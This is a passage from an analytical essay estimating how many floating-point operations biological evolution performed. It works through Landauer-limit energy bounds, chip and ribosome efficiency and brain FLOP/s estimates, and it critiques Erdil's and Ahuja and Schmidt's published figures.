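P is the power available in watts. The efficiency ε is the fraction of that power that can reach the process as useful work, and α is the energy one operation uses, expressed as a multiple of the Landauer limit. Summing over all the processes that handle information gives the total for an organism or a biosphere.

Part of ε is a matter of physics. Sunlight brings some entropy with it, so not even a perfect machine could turn all of it into work. If T is the Sun's temperature and T₀ that of the planet's surface, the usable share is

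1 − (4/3)(T₀/T) + (1/3)(T₀/T)^4

This comes to 93% for 5,800 K and 300 K. With α = 1 and no other losses, the formula gives about 4 × 10^37 operations a second for the Earth, or 1.3 × 10^45 a year. The rest of ε depends on biology and is much smaller. Scharf and Witkowski cite 3–6% as the share of sunlight that land plants turn into sugar.

Scharf and Witkowski estimate α from the way cells build proteins. Picking one amino acid out of twenty equally likely kinds takes at least kT ln 20, or 1.24 × 10^-20 joules. Cells use about 3.2 × 10^-19 joules for each one, supplied by four molecules of ATP, the cell's main energy carrier. Scharf and Witkowski round this to about ten times the Landauer limit, give or take an order of magnitude. The energy used is actually about 26 times kT ln 20, and about 110 times the minimum energy for erasing one bit. For DNA they use 10^-19 joules per operation,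 which is about 36 times the Landauer limit at 15 °C.

Their worked example for the Earth uses a 2015 estimate by Hanna Landenmark and colleagues that all the DNA on the planet contains about 5 × 10^37 bases, the chemical letters of the genetic code. When a cell uses a gene, it copies the gene's bases into RNA at roughly 10 to 40 a second. If every base on Earth were always being copied, cells would copy up to about 10^39 bases each second.

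The energy bound is useful here because it shows that this count, which is based on other evidence, must be far too high. At 10^-19 joules each, the operations would need 10^20 watts, almost a thousand times the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. Even if each operation used only the energy of a single erasure at the Landauer limit, they would need more than twenty times the absorbed sunlight.

Scharf and Witkowski estimate the biosphere's power budget at about 10^14 watts, which is consistent with the hundred billion tonnes of carbon that life stores each year. That could power at most 10^33 DNA operations a second. They lower this to less than 10^30 to 10^32 using the power consumption of single cells. But those cells come from places with very little energy, and a growing bacterium uses far more power than a starving one, so 10^33 is the safer upper limit. The top of their range would also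 require 10 trillion watts at their own figure for energy per operation, but they give 1 trillion. Even 10^33 is less than a ten-thousandth of the number of bit erasures per second that the Earth's sunlight could power at the Landauer limit.

### Operations that erase nothing

The Landauer limit applies only to operations that erase information. An operation that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0 loses no information, because anyone who has the output can work out the input, so there is no minimum amount of heat it must release. The same is true of copying a bit into an empty memory. An AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, does lose information, since an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. If the inputs are random and the machine discards them, each use of the gate releases at least 1.19 times the Landauer limit as heat. People often state the limit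 more broadly. *Does a Computer have an Arrow of Time?* (2007) collects several versions from the literature, including the overly strong claim that computation as such requires irreversible processes and heat.

A computer could avoid using most of this energy by discarding no information. Its memory would then fill up with intermediate results, but in 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett found a way to clear it. The computer copies out its answer and then runs the computation backwards, which returns the memory to its starting state without erasing anything. In principle, such a reversible computer could perform any number of steps on very little energy if it ran slowly enough.

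Wolpert does not think that this gets around the limit. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), an interview about computation in the brain, he objects that reusing the machine requires erasing its old input and everything it stored along the way, which cancels the saving. He is right about the old input, but Bennett's method seems to answer the rest of the objection, because running the computation backwards clears the intermediate results. A long computation with a short input and a short answer could then involve far more operations than erasures.

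10^54 is an upper bound on the number of operations that the Earth's energy could have powered only if life does very little reversible computing. That assumption looks safe, because reversible computing requires slow, nearly frictionless steps and a complete record of what has happened, while cells work quickly in warm water and animals may need to decide quickly to avoid predators. *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?* (Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues, 2024) discusses efficient biological computers, and even these use roughly ten to a hundred times the energy of the Landauer limit.

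Another loophole concerns erasure itself. Landauer's limit, in its modern form, depends on how much a system's entropy drops. Many models treat cells as being in a steady state, in which entropy stays the same on average, and Wolpert and colleagues point out that the limit for such a system is zero. This is because each time a cell or a brain erases something, new inputs make its memory unpredictable again. An ideal machine could collect kT ln 2 of work whenever a bit became random and use it for the next erasure, so it could keep erasing forever with no new energy.

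Dividing energy by kT ln 2 assumes organisms do not recover energy in this way. In the interview, Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy asked Wolpert about the same division for the human brain, whose 20 watts would be enough for around 10^22 erasures a second. Wolpert accepted it as a rough first upper bound. He thought that no physics journal would publish it, that a rigorous version would need a large research project, and that the brain's real figure was probably much lower.

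Most of the other complications lower the true number of erasures. Wolpert and colleagues call Landauer's bound "almost useless" for analysing real computers, which have to finish on time, repeat the same cycle whatever the input, and build large operations out of small separate parts. For example, two memories that always hold the same value contain only one bit between them, but a device that erases each separately uses at least the energy needed to erase two. All of these constraints raise the energy per erasure, so ignoring them only makes the upper bound on erasures looser. Erdil agreed with a commenter that the bound was very loose, but replied that it is much easier to justify than a tighter one when nobody understands the physical computation very well.

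It is harder to decide which processes under the ceiling to count as computation. Wolpert and colleagues report that researchers have no agreed way to decide what computation a given physical system performs. Scharf and Witkowski count the copying of DNA but not the making of ATP, although both are chemical reactions in the same cell.

The choice of what counts as an operation can change the answer enormously. For example, the gram of water falling one metre releases enough energy for about 3 × 10^18 erasures at 300 K, but all of its 3 × 10^22 molecules move. If each molecule's change of position counted as an operation, the fall would contain about ten thousand times more operations than the number of erasures its energy allows. This would not break Landauer's limit, because the molecules' motion as they fall erases nothing. The limit can cap evolution's computation only if a typical operation,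 however defined, discards at least about one bit. Ordinary computer arithmetic does, since nobody can recover two numbers from their sum alone.

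## From bit erasures to floating-point operations

The sunlight that the Earth absorbs could pay for about 10^45 bit erasures a year, or 10^54 in a billion years. To turn that into FLOP, we have to decide how many erasures one FLOP takes, how far above the Landauer limit living things operate, and how much of the sunlight they used. Erdil dealt with all three by taking off round numbers of orders of magnitude. In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* he gives only the first and last figures, but Ahuja and Schmidt list the steps between them:

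| Step | Orders of magnitude removed | Left per year | Does the step preserve an upper bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer limit at 3 K | | 10^47 erasures | |
| The Earth's surface is near 300 K | 2 | 10^45 erasures | Yes |
| One FLOP takes many erasures | 2–3 | 10^42 to 10^43 FLOP | Yes, for ordinary digital arithmetic |
| Real systems run above the limit | 4–5 | 10^37 to 10^39 FLOP | No, this is a guess |
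| Most energy does not serve evolution | 2–3 | 10^34 to 10^37 FLOP | Roughly, given the carbon record |

Erdil settled on 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. His ranges give totals from 10^43 to 10^46, with a middle of about 3 × 10^44, so he rounded up a little, as one should for an upper bound. But an upper bound should use the smallest discount at every step, which gives 10^46.

Without the last two discounts, the total is 10^51 to 10^52 FLOP. This estimate relies only on physics and the design of ordinary digital circuits. The two discounts, which lower the total by six to eight orders of magnitude, depend on facts about life.

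Crockford's carbon total supports the discount for unused energy. Reducing the energy by three orders of magnitude still leaves enough for all the photosynthesis that has ever occurred, and reducing it by two leaves ten times as much. The result remains an upper bound if the carbon total is about right and organisms compute only with energy they have stored. Applying this discount but not the one for inefficiency gives 10^48 to 10^50 FLOP.

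The remaining discount, of four to five orders of magnitude for real systems, is the largest of the four. No physical law requires it, so the estimate is still an upper bound only if every process that counts as computation wastes at least that much energy.

### Why one FLOP takes many erasures

Suppose a machine adds two 8-bit numbers, keeps an 8-bit answer and discards the original numbers. It starts with 16 bits and ends with 8, so it has to erase about 8. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) adds a little for intermediate steps and rounds this to 10 erasures per 8-bit FLOP. By the same reasoning, a FLOP on 64-bit numbers, the usual format in scientific computing, takes at least about 64 erasures.

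Real circuits erase far more, because they perform each operation using small parts that discard their inputs separately. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers works like long multiplication on paper. It first multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, using 16 AND gates, and then adds up the columns with 12 small adders. Each AND gate uses 1.19 times the Landauer limit, so the 16 gates together use the energy of at least 19 erasures before any adding begins. An ideal machine that took in the same two numbers and returned a 4-bit answer would need the energy of little more than four erasures.

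In a later paper, *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) count 368 transistors in the 4-bit multiplier and say a clever design might need only 300. Typically only about a tenth of a chip's transistors switch in each cycle, so their minimum is 30 switches per FLOP. Their maximum is 3,000, because a working processor also needs circuits to control the calculation.

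These overheads are large in practice. NVIDIA's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, has 80 billion transistors, runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second and performs 989 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s. It therefore has about 148,000 transistors for each operation it completes in a cycle. Some of them serve other number formats, but Ho and colleagues think at least a third, or about 49,000, are for 16-bit arithmetic. A bare 16-bit multiplier would need roughly 4,800, about a tenth as many.

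Erdil's figure of 100 to 1,000 erasures per FLOP is within the range of 30 to 3,000. Because it is above the logical minimum, it could put the total below the true ceiling. At 10 erasures per FLOP, the sunlight Earth receives in a billion years could power 10^53 FLOP. How far below the ceiling the total falls depends partly on the definition of a FLOP. For 32-bit arithmetic, the logical minimum is about 32 erasures, so a figure of 100 is too high by a factor of three at most, which makes little difference to this estimate.

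### How far chips are from the limit

Computers provide a check on the other discount because engineers can measure both their operations and their energy use. The most efficient supercomputer in the June 2026 ranking by TOP500 (2026) is KAIROS, at the University of Toulouse. It performs 7.3 × 10^10 FLOP per joule on 64-bit numbers. The ten most efficient machines were still the same in November, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026).

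AI chips do more FLOP per joule, mainly because they work with shorter numbers. NVIDIA's peak figures for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of its Rubin chips come to 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP per joule at 16 bits, 7 × 10^12 at 8 bits and 1.4 × 10^13 at 4 bits. Shorter numbers save so much energy because the simplest way to multiply needs a gate for every pair of digits, so halving the length of the numbers removes three quarters of the gates.

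One joule pays for 3.5 × 10^20 erasures at 300 K. Dividing that by FLOP per joule gives the number of erasures that the energy of one FLOP could have paid for:

| System | Bits per number | FLOP per joule | Energy of one FLOP, in erasures at the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS, measured | 64 | 7.3 × 10^10 | 5 × 10^9 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 16 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 2.5 × 10^8 |
| NVIDIA Rubin site | 16 | 1.6 × 10^12 | 2 × 10^8 |
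| NVIDIA Rubin site | 4 | 1.4 × 10^13 | 2.5 × 10^7 |
| Life, by Erdil's discounts | Not stated | 3.5 × 10^12 to 3.5 × 10^14 | 10^6 to 10^8 |
| Practical limit for silicon (Ho and colleagues) | 4 | 4.7 × 10^15 | 7 × 10^4 |
| Logical minimum (Forethought) | 8 | 3 × 10^19 | 10 |

Erdil's row combines his discount for erasures per FLOP with his discount for inefficiency, for a total of six to eight orders of magnitude. This amounts to assuming that living things perform about as many operations per joule as the best AI hardware of 2026, or up to a hundred times more. That would be a generous estimate for most of what goes on in a forest, but it isn't a limit.

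Ho and colleagues give two main reasons for the large gap between the practical limit for silicon and the logical minimum. The first is reliability. A transistor holds a bit behind an energy barrier, and if the barrier is only as high as the Landauer limit, random thermal motion will often flip the bit. Preventing errors takes a barrier ten to a hundred times higher, and today's circuits turn nearly all of that energy into heat whenever a transistor switches. The second is wiring. Sending a signal means charging a wire, which takes energy in proportion to its length, and the energy needed per centimetre has barely fallen in over a decade.

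Ho and colleagues drew random values for each of these quantities from the ranges they considered plausible. The geometric mean of the results was 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP per joule at 4 bits, give or take a factor of five. They expect 16-bit arithmetic to take 16 times as much energy as 4-bit, so chips could become about 200 times as efficient as the H100 at 16 bits. These estimates assume conventional silicon chips that dissipate the energy stored in each bit, so they don't limit the efficiency of a cell, which has neither transistors nor metal wires.

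### The energy used to make a protein

Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues (2017) compared cells directly with the Landauer limit in *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells*. They count a biological process as computation if it is reliable and repeatable, and especially if it can be modeled as a digital operation. One such process is translation, in which a molecular machine called a ribosome reads a strand of RNA and strings amino acids together in the order the RNA specifies.

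They made this comparison by calculation alone, dividing the known energy use of a ribosome by the least energy that any physical process could use to produce one particular sequence of 325 amino acids, the length of an average protein. Per amino acid, the two energies are the same as in Scharf and Witkowski's estimate, so the ratio is again about 26. Each amino acid takes four ATP molecules, two to attach it to the molecule that carries it to the ribosome and two to join it to the chain.

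The abstract rounds the ratio to "about an order of magnitude", and Scientific American's *To Find Life in the Universe, Find the Computation* describes it more loosely as within a factor of 10.

The ratio depends on how one counts the possible starting states. If even two amino acid molecules of the same kind count as distinguishable, the theoretical minimum rises and the ratio falls to 16. If the cell starts with exactly the amino acids the protein needs, the ratio is 27. Kempes and colleagues also leave out the entropy lost when freely drifting molecules are joined into a chain, so the ribosome may be closer to the limit than they calculate.

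A whole cell has overheads that a single ribosome does not. The smallest bacteria use most of their translation to replace damaged proteins, so they use over ten times more energy for each amino acid that contributes to growth. In large bacteria, yeast and mammalian cells, this overhead almost disappears. Copying DNA is less efficient than making protein, because it uses 12 molecules of ATP per letter, which is 165 times the minimum.

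So two of the most basic information-handling processes in biology run one to two orders of magnitude above the limit. Erdil applies a discount of four to five orders of magnitude to everything. If molecular operations count as part of evolution's computation, his discount is too large by a factor of about a hundred to several thousand, and 10^45 is no longer an upper bound. Replacing his discount with the ribosome's factor of 26 and keeping his other steps gives about 5 × 10^46 to 5 × 10^48 FLOP.

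Even actual protein synthesis may come close to Erdil's figure. Kempes and colleagues use the growth rates of the slowest-growing species to estimate that the world's bacteria add at least 1.9 × 10^30 amino acids to proteins every second. At that rate, the total over a billion years is 6 × 10^46. Choosing one of 20 amino acids specifies 4.3 bits, so at Erdil's 100 to 1,000 erasures per FLOP, this is equivalent to 2.5 × 10^44 to 2.5 × 10^45 FLOP. The real rate could be much higher, since it varies by many orders of magnitude with the size and growth rate of the cells. The billion-year total also depends on today's bacterial population being typical of that period.

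Kempes and colleagues count translation, in which a cell strings amino acids together, as computation. They consider it only a fraction of what a cell computes, so including the cell's other computations would increase the total. One can object that stringing amino acids together is manufacturing, since nobody would call it computation if it happened in a factory.

Erdil's discount is much easier to defend for nerve cells. Kempes and colleagues cite estimates that the energy used by synapses, the junctions between neurons, is 10^5 to 10^8 times the Landauer limit. Wolpert, a co-author of the ribosome calculation, told Open Philanthropy that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its output fibre, and that he expects this to be very far from the theoretical limit. Riedel suggests in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020) that nerves need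 some of the extra energy for redundancy, because they are large systems with many moving parts. A discount of four to five orders of magnitude is therefore cautious if only neurons count.

### The exchange between Cannell and Erdil

Erdil gave the inefficiency of brains as one reason for his discounts, and linked to *Brain Efficiency*, an essay by Jacob Cannell, another LessWrong writer. Cannell objected in the comments that he had written the essay to refute that claim. *Brain Efficiency* argues that the brain is probably within about one order of magnitude of the practical limit for a computer of its size.

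He accepts Landauer's formula but thinks people compare the brain with the wrong number. At the Landauer limit of about 0.02 electronvolts per bit, a switch gives the wrong answer almost half the time, and at 0.1 electronvolts about one time in a hundred. He uses 1 electronvolt for a dependable switch, around 56 times the limit.

A brain also consists mostly of wiring. Cannell treats a nerve fibre as a row of switches about a nanometre long, each of which has to use this energy again to pass a bit along. He estimates that reliable signalling through all the fibres in a human brain takes roughly 1 watt, compared with the 10 watts or so that he thinks the brain uses for computation. Synapses add a similar amount. A synapse handles its signal as a varying amount of electric charge, and he calculates that about 100,000 charge carriers have to cross for the result to be as precise as an 8-bit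 number.

In the comments he added an argument from computer chips. Evolution and the semiconductor industry have arrived at roughly similar efficiencies, which he thinks would be an unlikely coincidence unless both were near a real limit. His example was NVIDIA's RTX 4090 graphics card, which has 76 billion transistors, runs at 2.2 billion cycles a second and uses 450 watts. He put its energy per switch at 3.7 × 10^-17 joules, about 200 times his figure of 1 electronvolt, and attributed 90% of that to wires, which leaves only about 20 times his figure. He seems to have made a slip in the division, because his inputs give 2.7 × 10^-18 joules. But he also assumed that every transistor switches in every cycle. If a tenth of them do, as Ho and colleagues think typical, the energy per switch is 2.7 × 10^-17 joules and his conclusion still holds.

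A later LessWrong post, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, disputes the physics. A reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but a machine erasing the bit could in principle recover all but kT ln 2 of that energy. Moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. A digital circuit could also multiply two 8-bit numbers for less than 0.32 electronvolts, while Cannell's figure for a synapse is about 6,000. Cannell replied that brains, like all the computers people now build, do waste the energy in each bit, but he agreed that he should speak of limits on "conventional computation".

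Cannell may still be right about brains, even though the post is right about thermodynamics. The practical limit is the relevant one for estimating the computation done by evolution, because animals never had superconducting nerves.

Erdil was replying to Cannell when he said that a loose bound is easier to justify than a tight one. He added that correcting for Cannell's points would change the total by only about five orders of magnitude, which he had already included in 10^45. These replies are somewhat inconsistent, because the bound that is easy to justify is the uncorrected one, 10^51 to 10^52 FLOP. Justifying a bound that includes the correction requires showing that life could not have done better.

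Cannell's essay partly shows this for brains. If an operation in a synapse needs at least 6,000 electronvolts, a joule can power at most 10^15 of them. Multiplying by the energy Erdil allows for evolution, about 4 × 10^30 to 4 × 10^31 joules, gives 4 × 10^45 to 4 × 10^46 operations. That is slightly above Erdil's figure, but it assumes that synapses used all of this energy, when most of it powered plants and microbes, which have no synapses. So 10^45 FLOP is probably a safe upper bound for nervous systems.

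The argument does not apply to molecular machines such as ribosomes, which have no long wires to charge. Cannell himself remarked that evolution quickly produced molecular machines that work "right at the landauer limit".

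## Using the efficiency of brains and bodies instead

Erdil had to guess how far above the Landauer limit living things operate. Ahuja and Schmidt instead use the measured power consumption of humans, which is about 20 watts for the brain and about 100 watts for the whole body. Dividing an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s by either figure gives the operations per joule needed for the calculation.

The argument is that most of the energy reaching the Earth isn't used to process information, whereas a person spends about a fifth of their energy on the brain, which does little else. The average joule that arrived over the last billion years therefore supported less computation than the average joule a person uses, so treating every joule as if a person had used it should overstate the total computation.

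The ceiling would hold even if another brain, such as a bee's, computed more per joule than a human's, because hardly any sunlight ends up powering brains of any kind. There is also some reason to think that brains are efficient. Wolpert told Open Philanthropy that the brain's enormous energy use suggests natural selection has optimised it heavily, although he said we are "basically clueless" about how it computes. *Information Thermodynamics* reports that a brain's energy use rises in proportion to its number of neurons, so the human figure is a reasonable estimate for other species, provided that their neurons do similar work.

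The caloric version divides by the energy the whole body uses. *More than MACs*, a review of brain-inspired computing, gives a reason for including the whole body when estimating the energy used in learning (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025). The body may help gather the information the brain learns from.

Ahuja and Schmidt's results, in FLOP, are:

| Approach | Upper bound | Lower bound | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
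| Landauer limit | 6.19 × 10^46 | 6.19 × 10^35 | 6.19 × 10^41 |
| Whole body | 1.67 × 10^40 | 1.79 × 10^35 | 1.79 × 10^37 |
| Brain | 6.07 × 10^40 | 1.73 × 10^36 | 8.67 × 10^37 |

They suggest that readers who accept the method replace Cotra's 10^41 FLOP with the upper bound for the whole body. The text gives this bound as 1.79 × 10^40, but the table gives 1.67 × 10^40. The text's figure combines the digits of the best guess with the exponent of the upper bound, so it is probably a mistake. Both figures round to the 2 × 10^40 in their summary.

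### How many FLOP/s a brain is worth

The brain's FLOP/s figure comes from Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*. Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any task the brain can do, given the right software. This differs from asking how many operations the brain performs, and he warns against treating his answer as the brain's unique equivalent in FLOP/s.

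His main method is to count events in the brain and estimate how much arithmetic it would take to reproduce each one. A human brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Each synapse receives a spike, the electrical pulse a neuron sends, 0.1 to 1 times a second. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses each second, and at 1 to 100 FLOP each, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

A computer would also have to work out when each of about 10^11 neurons fires. The cost depends on the model of the neuron:

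- The simple rule used in artificial neural networks takes 1 FLOP. Applying it every 10 milliseconds comes to 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain.
- A simplified model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 FLOP per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s.
- The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which describes how ions flow through the neuron's membrane, takes 120 FLOP per tenth of a millisecond, or about 10^17 FLOP/s.
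- A deep neural network that other researchers trained to imitate a very detailed model of one cortical neuron takes about 10 million FLOP per millisecond, or 10^21 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith thinks that the Hodgkin–Huxley model already has more detail than the task needs, so he uses 10^17 as his high estimate.

As a check, Carlsmith compares parts of the brain with software that does a similar job. Moravec estimated that the retina's work takes a billion calculations a second, which scales up to 10^12 to 10^15 for the whole brain. Neural networks that predict the retina's output in detail need far more arithmetic, and scaling those up gives 10^16 to 10^20. Carlsmith gives these comparisons less weight, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and partly because nobody knows how much of the networks' arithmetic is necessary.

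His highest figure is based on the brain's energy use. At body temperature the Landauer limit is about 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit erased, so 20 watts is enough for at most 7 × 10^21 bit erasures a second. *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026) repeats the calculation with less rounding and gets 6.7 × 10^21, or 78 billion a second for each neuron. If a FLOP erases at least one bit, an ordinary computer running on 20 watts could also perform at most 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

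Carlsmith uses an analogy to explain why this is not a strict limit on the computation needed to match the brain. Suppose an old bridge contains at most 100,000 pounds of mortar, and each brick in a bridge needs one pound. If the old bridge is made of brick, 100,000 bricks are enough to build another, but if it is made of steel, we can infer very little from the mortar about how many bricks we need. The brain may likewise do something that erases few bits but takes many FLOP to reproduce.

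He still thinks it very unlikely that the requirement exceeds 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, mainly because the brain's parts use so much energy. A single spike in the cortex uses 10 billion to 100 billion times kT. Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do the equivalent of one FLOP. The brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules a second, which would limit it to 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

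Carlsmith thinks that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the chance that the task needs more than 10^21 at less than 10%. Later work has not narrowed this range much. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts his 10^15. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 and gives the range in the literature as 10^15 to 10^17.

*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a much higher estimate for the brain's maximum, 6.24 × 10^18 operations a second on 64-bit numbers. Assuming that each operation erases 128 bits, it calculates a minimum power of 2.37 watts, and it attributes about 3 watts of the brain's real consumption to computing and communication. The brain would therefore be using only 1.26 times the Landauer limit. That is very hard to reconcile with the energy that spikes and synapses use, so the operation count is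 probably far too high.

### Operations per joule

At 10^15 FLOP/s and 20 watts, a brain performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. Dividing by the body's 100 watts instead gives 10^13.

Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. The estimate doesn't use Carlsmith's figure and is based on 86 billion neurons that fire 0.7 times a second on average, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and a power use of 20 watts. If each operation counts as one FLOP, the top of the range is close to Carlsmith's central figure. Most of the 170 AI chips the review surveyed perform fewer than 3.5 trillion operations per joule, but Olin-Ammentorp expected the gap to narrow and perhaps close over the next decade. At low precision, NVIDIA's Rubin chips are already within the brain's range.

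The estimate is higher if one counts only the energy that goes directly into computing. *Dialog between artificial intelligence & natural intelligence* cites an energy audit in which computing in the cortex takes 0.1 watts and long-distance communication takes 3.5 watts. Dividing 10^15 FLOP/s by 0.1 watts gives 10^16 FLOP per joule, which is 200 times the figure for the whole brain. But an animal also has to power its brain's wiring and upkeep, so the whole brain's 20 watts is the better divisor here.

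Researchers are still revising their estimates of how much energy each process in the brain uses. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* reports that spikes take much less energy than older budgets assumed. The flow of sodium into a neuron during a spike is only 25% above the theoretical minimum. Recycling the tiny packets of chemicals that synapses release may take more energy than the older budgets allowed. These findings change the estimated share of energy each process uses but not the brain's total of about 20 watts, so they do not affect the estimate for evolution.

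### The missing factor

The Earth absorbs about 4 × 10^33 joules of sunlight in a billion years. That would be enough for 2 × 10^47 FLOP at the brain's efficiency of 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, or 4 × 10^46 FLOP at the whole body's 10^13 FLOP per joule. Ahuja and Schmidt's upper bounds are 6.07 × 10^40 and 1.67 × 10^40 FLOP respectively, both more than six orders of magnitude lower. Their best guesses are lower still.

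Choosing a different figure for the brain does not close the gap:

| Brain's FLOP/s | Basis | FLOP per joule at 20 W | Total from all absorbed sunlight, 1 billion years | Total from all energy stored by life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Carlsmith, low | 5 × 10^11 | 2 × 10^45 | 2 × 10^42 |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith, central | 5 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^47 | 2 × 10^44 |
| 10^17 | Carlsmith, high | 5 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^49 | 2 × 10^46 |
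| 2 × 10^19 | Ten ATP molecules per FLOP | 10^18 | 4 × 10^51 | 4 × 10^48 |
| 7 × 10^21 | Landauer limit | 3.5 × 10^20 | 1.4 × 10^54 | 1.4 × 10^51 |

Even the lowest total from sunlight, 2 × 10^45 FLOP, is more than 30,000 times Ahuja and Schmidt's upper bound for the brain version.

The digits of their results make it possible to work out the likely inputs. Sunlight of 340 watts per square metre, falling on the Earth's 5.1 × 10^14 square metres for 10^16 seconds, delivers 1.73 × 10^33 joules. (This is incident energy over Cotra's rounded length of time, and it is a little under half of the 4 × 10^33 joules above.) Multiplying it by 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule gives 8.67 × 10^46. Ahuja and Schmidt's best guess for the brain version is 8.67 × 10^37, which has the same digits and is exactly a billion times smaller. Their other results follow the same pattern:

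| Result | Inputs that reproduce its digits | Product of the inputs | Published value | Missing factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, best guess | 10^15 FLOP/s, 20 W | 8.67 × 10^46 | 8.67 × 10^37 | 10^-9 |
| Whole body, best guess | 10^15 FLOP/s, 2,000 kcal a day | 1.79 × 10^46 | 1.79 × 10^37 | 10^-9 |
| Brain, upper bound | 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, 20 W | 6.07 × 10^53 | 6.07 × 10^40 | 10^-13 |
| Whole body, upper bound | 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, 1,500 kcal a day | 1.67 × 10^53 | 1.67 × 10^40 | 10^-13 |
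| Landauer limit, upper bound | 2.8 × 10^-21 J per erasure | 6.19 × 10^53 | 6.19 × 10^46 | 10^-7 |

This reconstruction is an inference. The digits match to three figures, but the powers of ten could be divided differently between the inputs and the missing factor. For example, 7 × 10^17 FLOP/s with a factor of 10^-9 would give the same upper bounds for the brain and body.

Ahuja and Schmidt's report does not state the factor. The formulas on the overview page of *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution* don't contain one either.

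The factor could be a discount for sunlight that never powered any computation. Such a discount would be sensible, but it would contradict the argument that the method is safe because it counts every joule. Alternatively, the calculation may have left out the billion years. Rounding a billion years to 10^16 seconds makes a year 10^7 seconds long, so a billionth of the total is exactly one such year of sunlight. Neither explanation accounts for a factor of 10^-13 in the upper bounds. If the upper bounds do include that factor, they are discounted more than the best guesses, when they should be discounted less.

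The reconstruction also suggests that the upper bound for the brain version doesn't depend on how efficient brains are. Carlsmith obtained 7 × 10^21 by dividing 20 watts by the Landauer limit, so dividing that figure by 20 watts cancels the brain's power and leaves only the Landauer limit. The brain and Landauer versions therefore come to almost the same total, about 6 × 10^53, before the missing factors are applied. The published upper bounds differ by six orders of magnitude because one contains a factor of 10^-13 and the other a factor of 10^-7.

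Ahuja and Schmidt's claim that their estimate is lower than Cotra's 10^41 therefore depends entirely on a number they do not explain. Without that number, the brain version with Carlsmith's central figure gives an estimate about two million times Cotra's and 200 times Erdil's.

### Which discount the evidence supports

The carbon record supports a smaller discount. Life has stored about 3.9 × 10^30 joules since it began. At the brain's efficiency, that energy would support 2 × 10^44 FLOP, or 2 × 10^46 with Carlsmith's high figure of 10^17 FLOP/s. Erdil's estimate of 10^45 lies between the two. This is not very surprising, because his discounts imply 3.5 × 10^12 to 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP per joule, a range that already includes the brain's 5 × 10^13. Using the brain's efficiency instead of the Landauer limit therefore justifies Erdil's middle steps better but hardly changes his estimate.

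Bringing the ceiling below 10^41 FLOP would also require showing that animals used only a small share of life's energy. At 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, 10^41 FLOP takes 2 × 10^27 joules, about 1/2,000 of all the energy that life has stored. Similarly, the body version's ceiling of 1.67 × 10^40 FLOP requires that animals with nervous systems used less than about 1/2,300 of life's energy.

Today's eight billion people, at 100 watts each, use 8 × 10^11 watts. That is nearly 1% of the roughly 10^14 watts that life now stores, so one species alone uses about twenty times the permitted share. Human numbers are exceptional, and animals may have used a much smaller share for most of the last billion years. But justifying a ceiling this low requires evidence of how much animals ate over that time, and Ahuja and Schmidt provide none.

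A low upper bound also leaves out some processes that might count as computation. If joining amino acids into proteins counts, the estimate based on Kempes and colleagues' figures implies that bacteria alone have done the equivalent of at least 2.5 × 10^44 FLOP in a billion years. That is below the 2 × 10^47 FLOP from all absorbed sunlight, but thousands of times higher than Ahuja and Schmidt's upper bounds, which could then apply only to nervous systems.

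### Ahuja and Schmidt's own doubts

Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge that treating sunlight as if a brain had converted it into FLOP is not intuitive and "might be fundamentally flawed". They score each input in their model by how much it could vary, and many could vary by orders of magnitude. They single out the brain's FLOP/s, for which they quote Carlsmith's range of 10^12 to 7 × 10^21. With an input this uncertain, the three-digit precision of their results is meaningless.

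They doubt that FLOP is a suitable unit for evolution. They also warn that even the true number might be a poor guide to what a future AI system needs. It could be too low if much of what produced intelligence was not information processing.

Carlsmith shows how wrong a count of operations can be, even for a machine that people designed. NVIDIA's V100 chip has about 20 billion transistors and runs at about a billion cycles a second. Someone who did not know how it worked might assume one FLOP per transistor per cycle and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Nobody knows whether counting spikes and synapses overestimates the brain's computation in the same way.

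## Comparison with counts of neurons, DNA and cells

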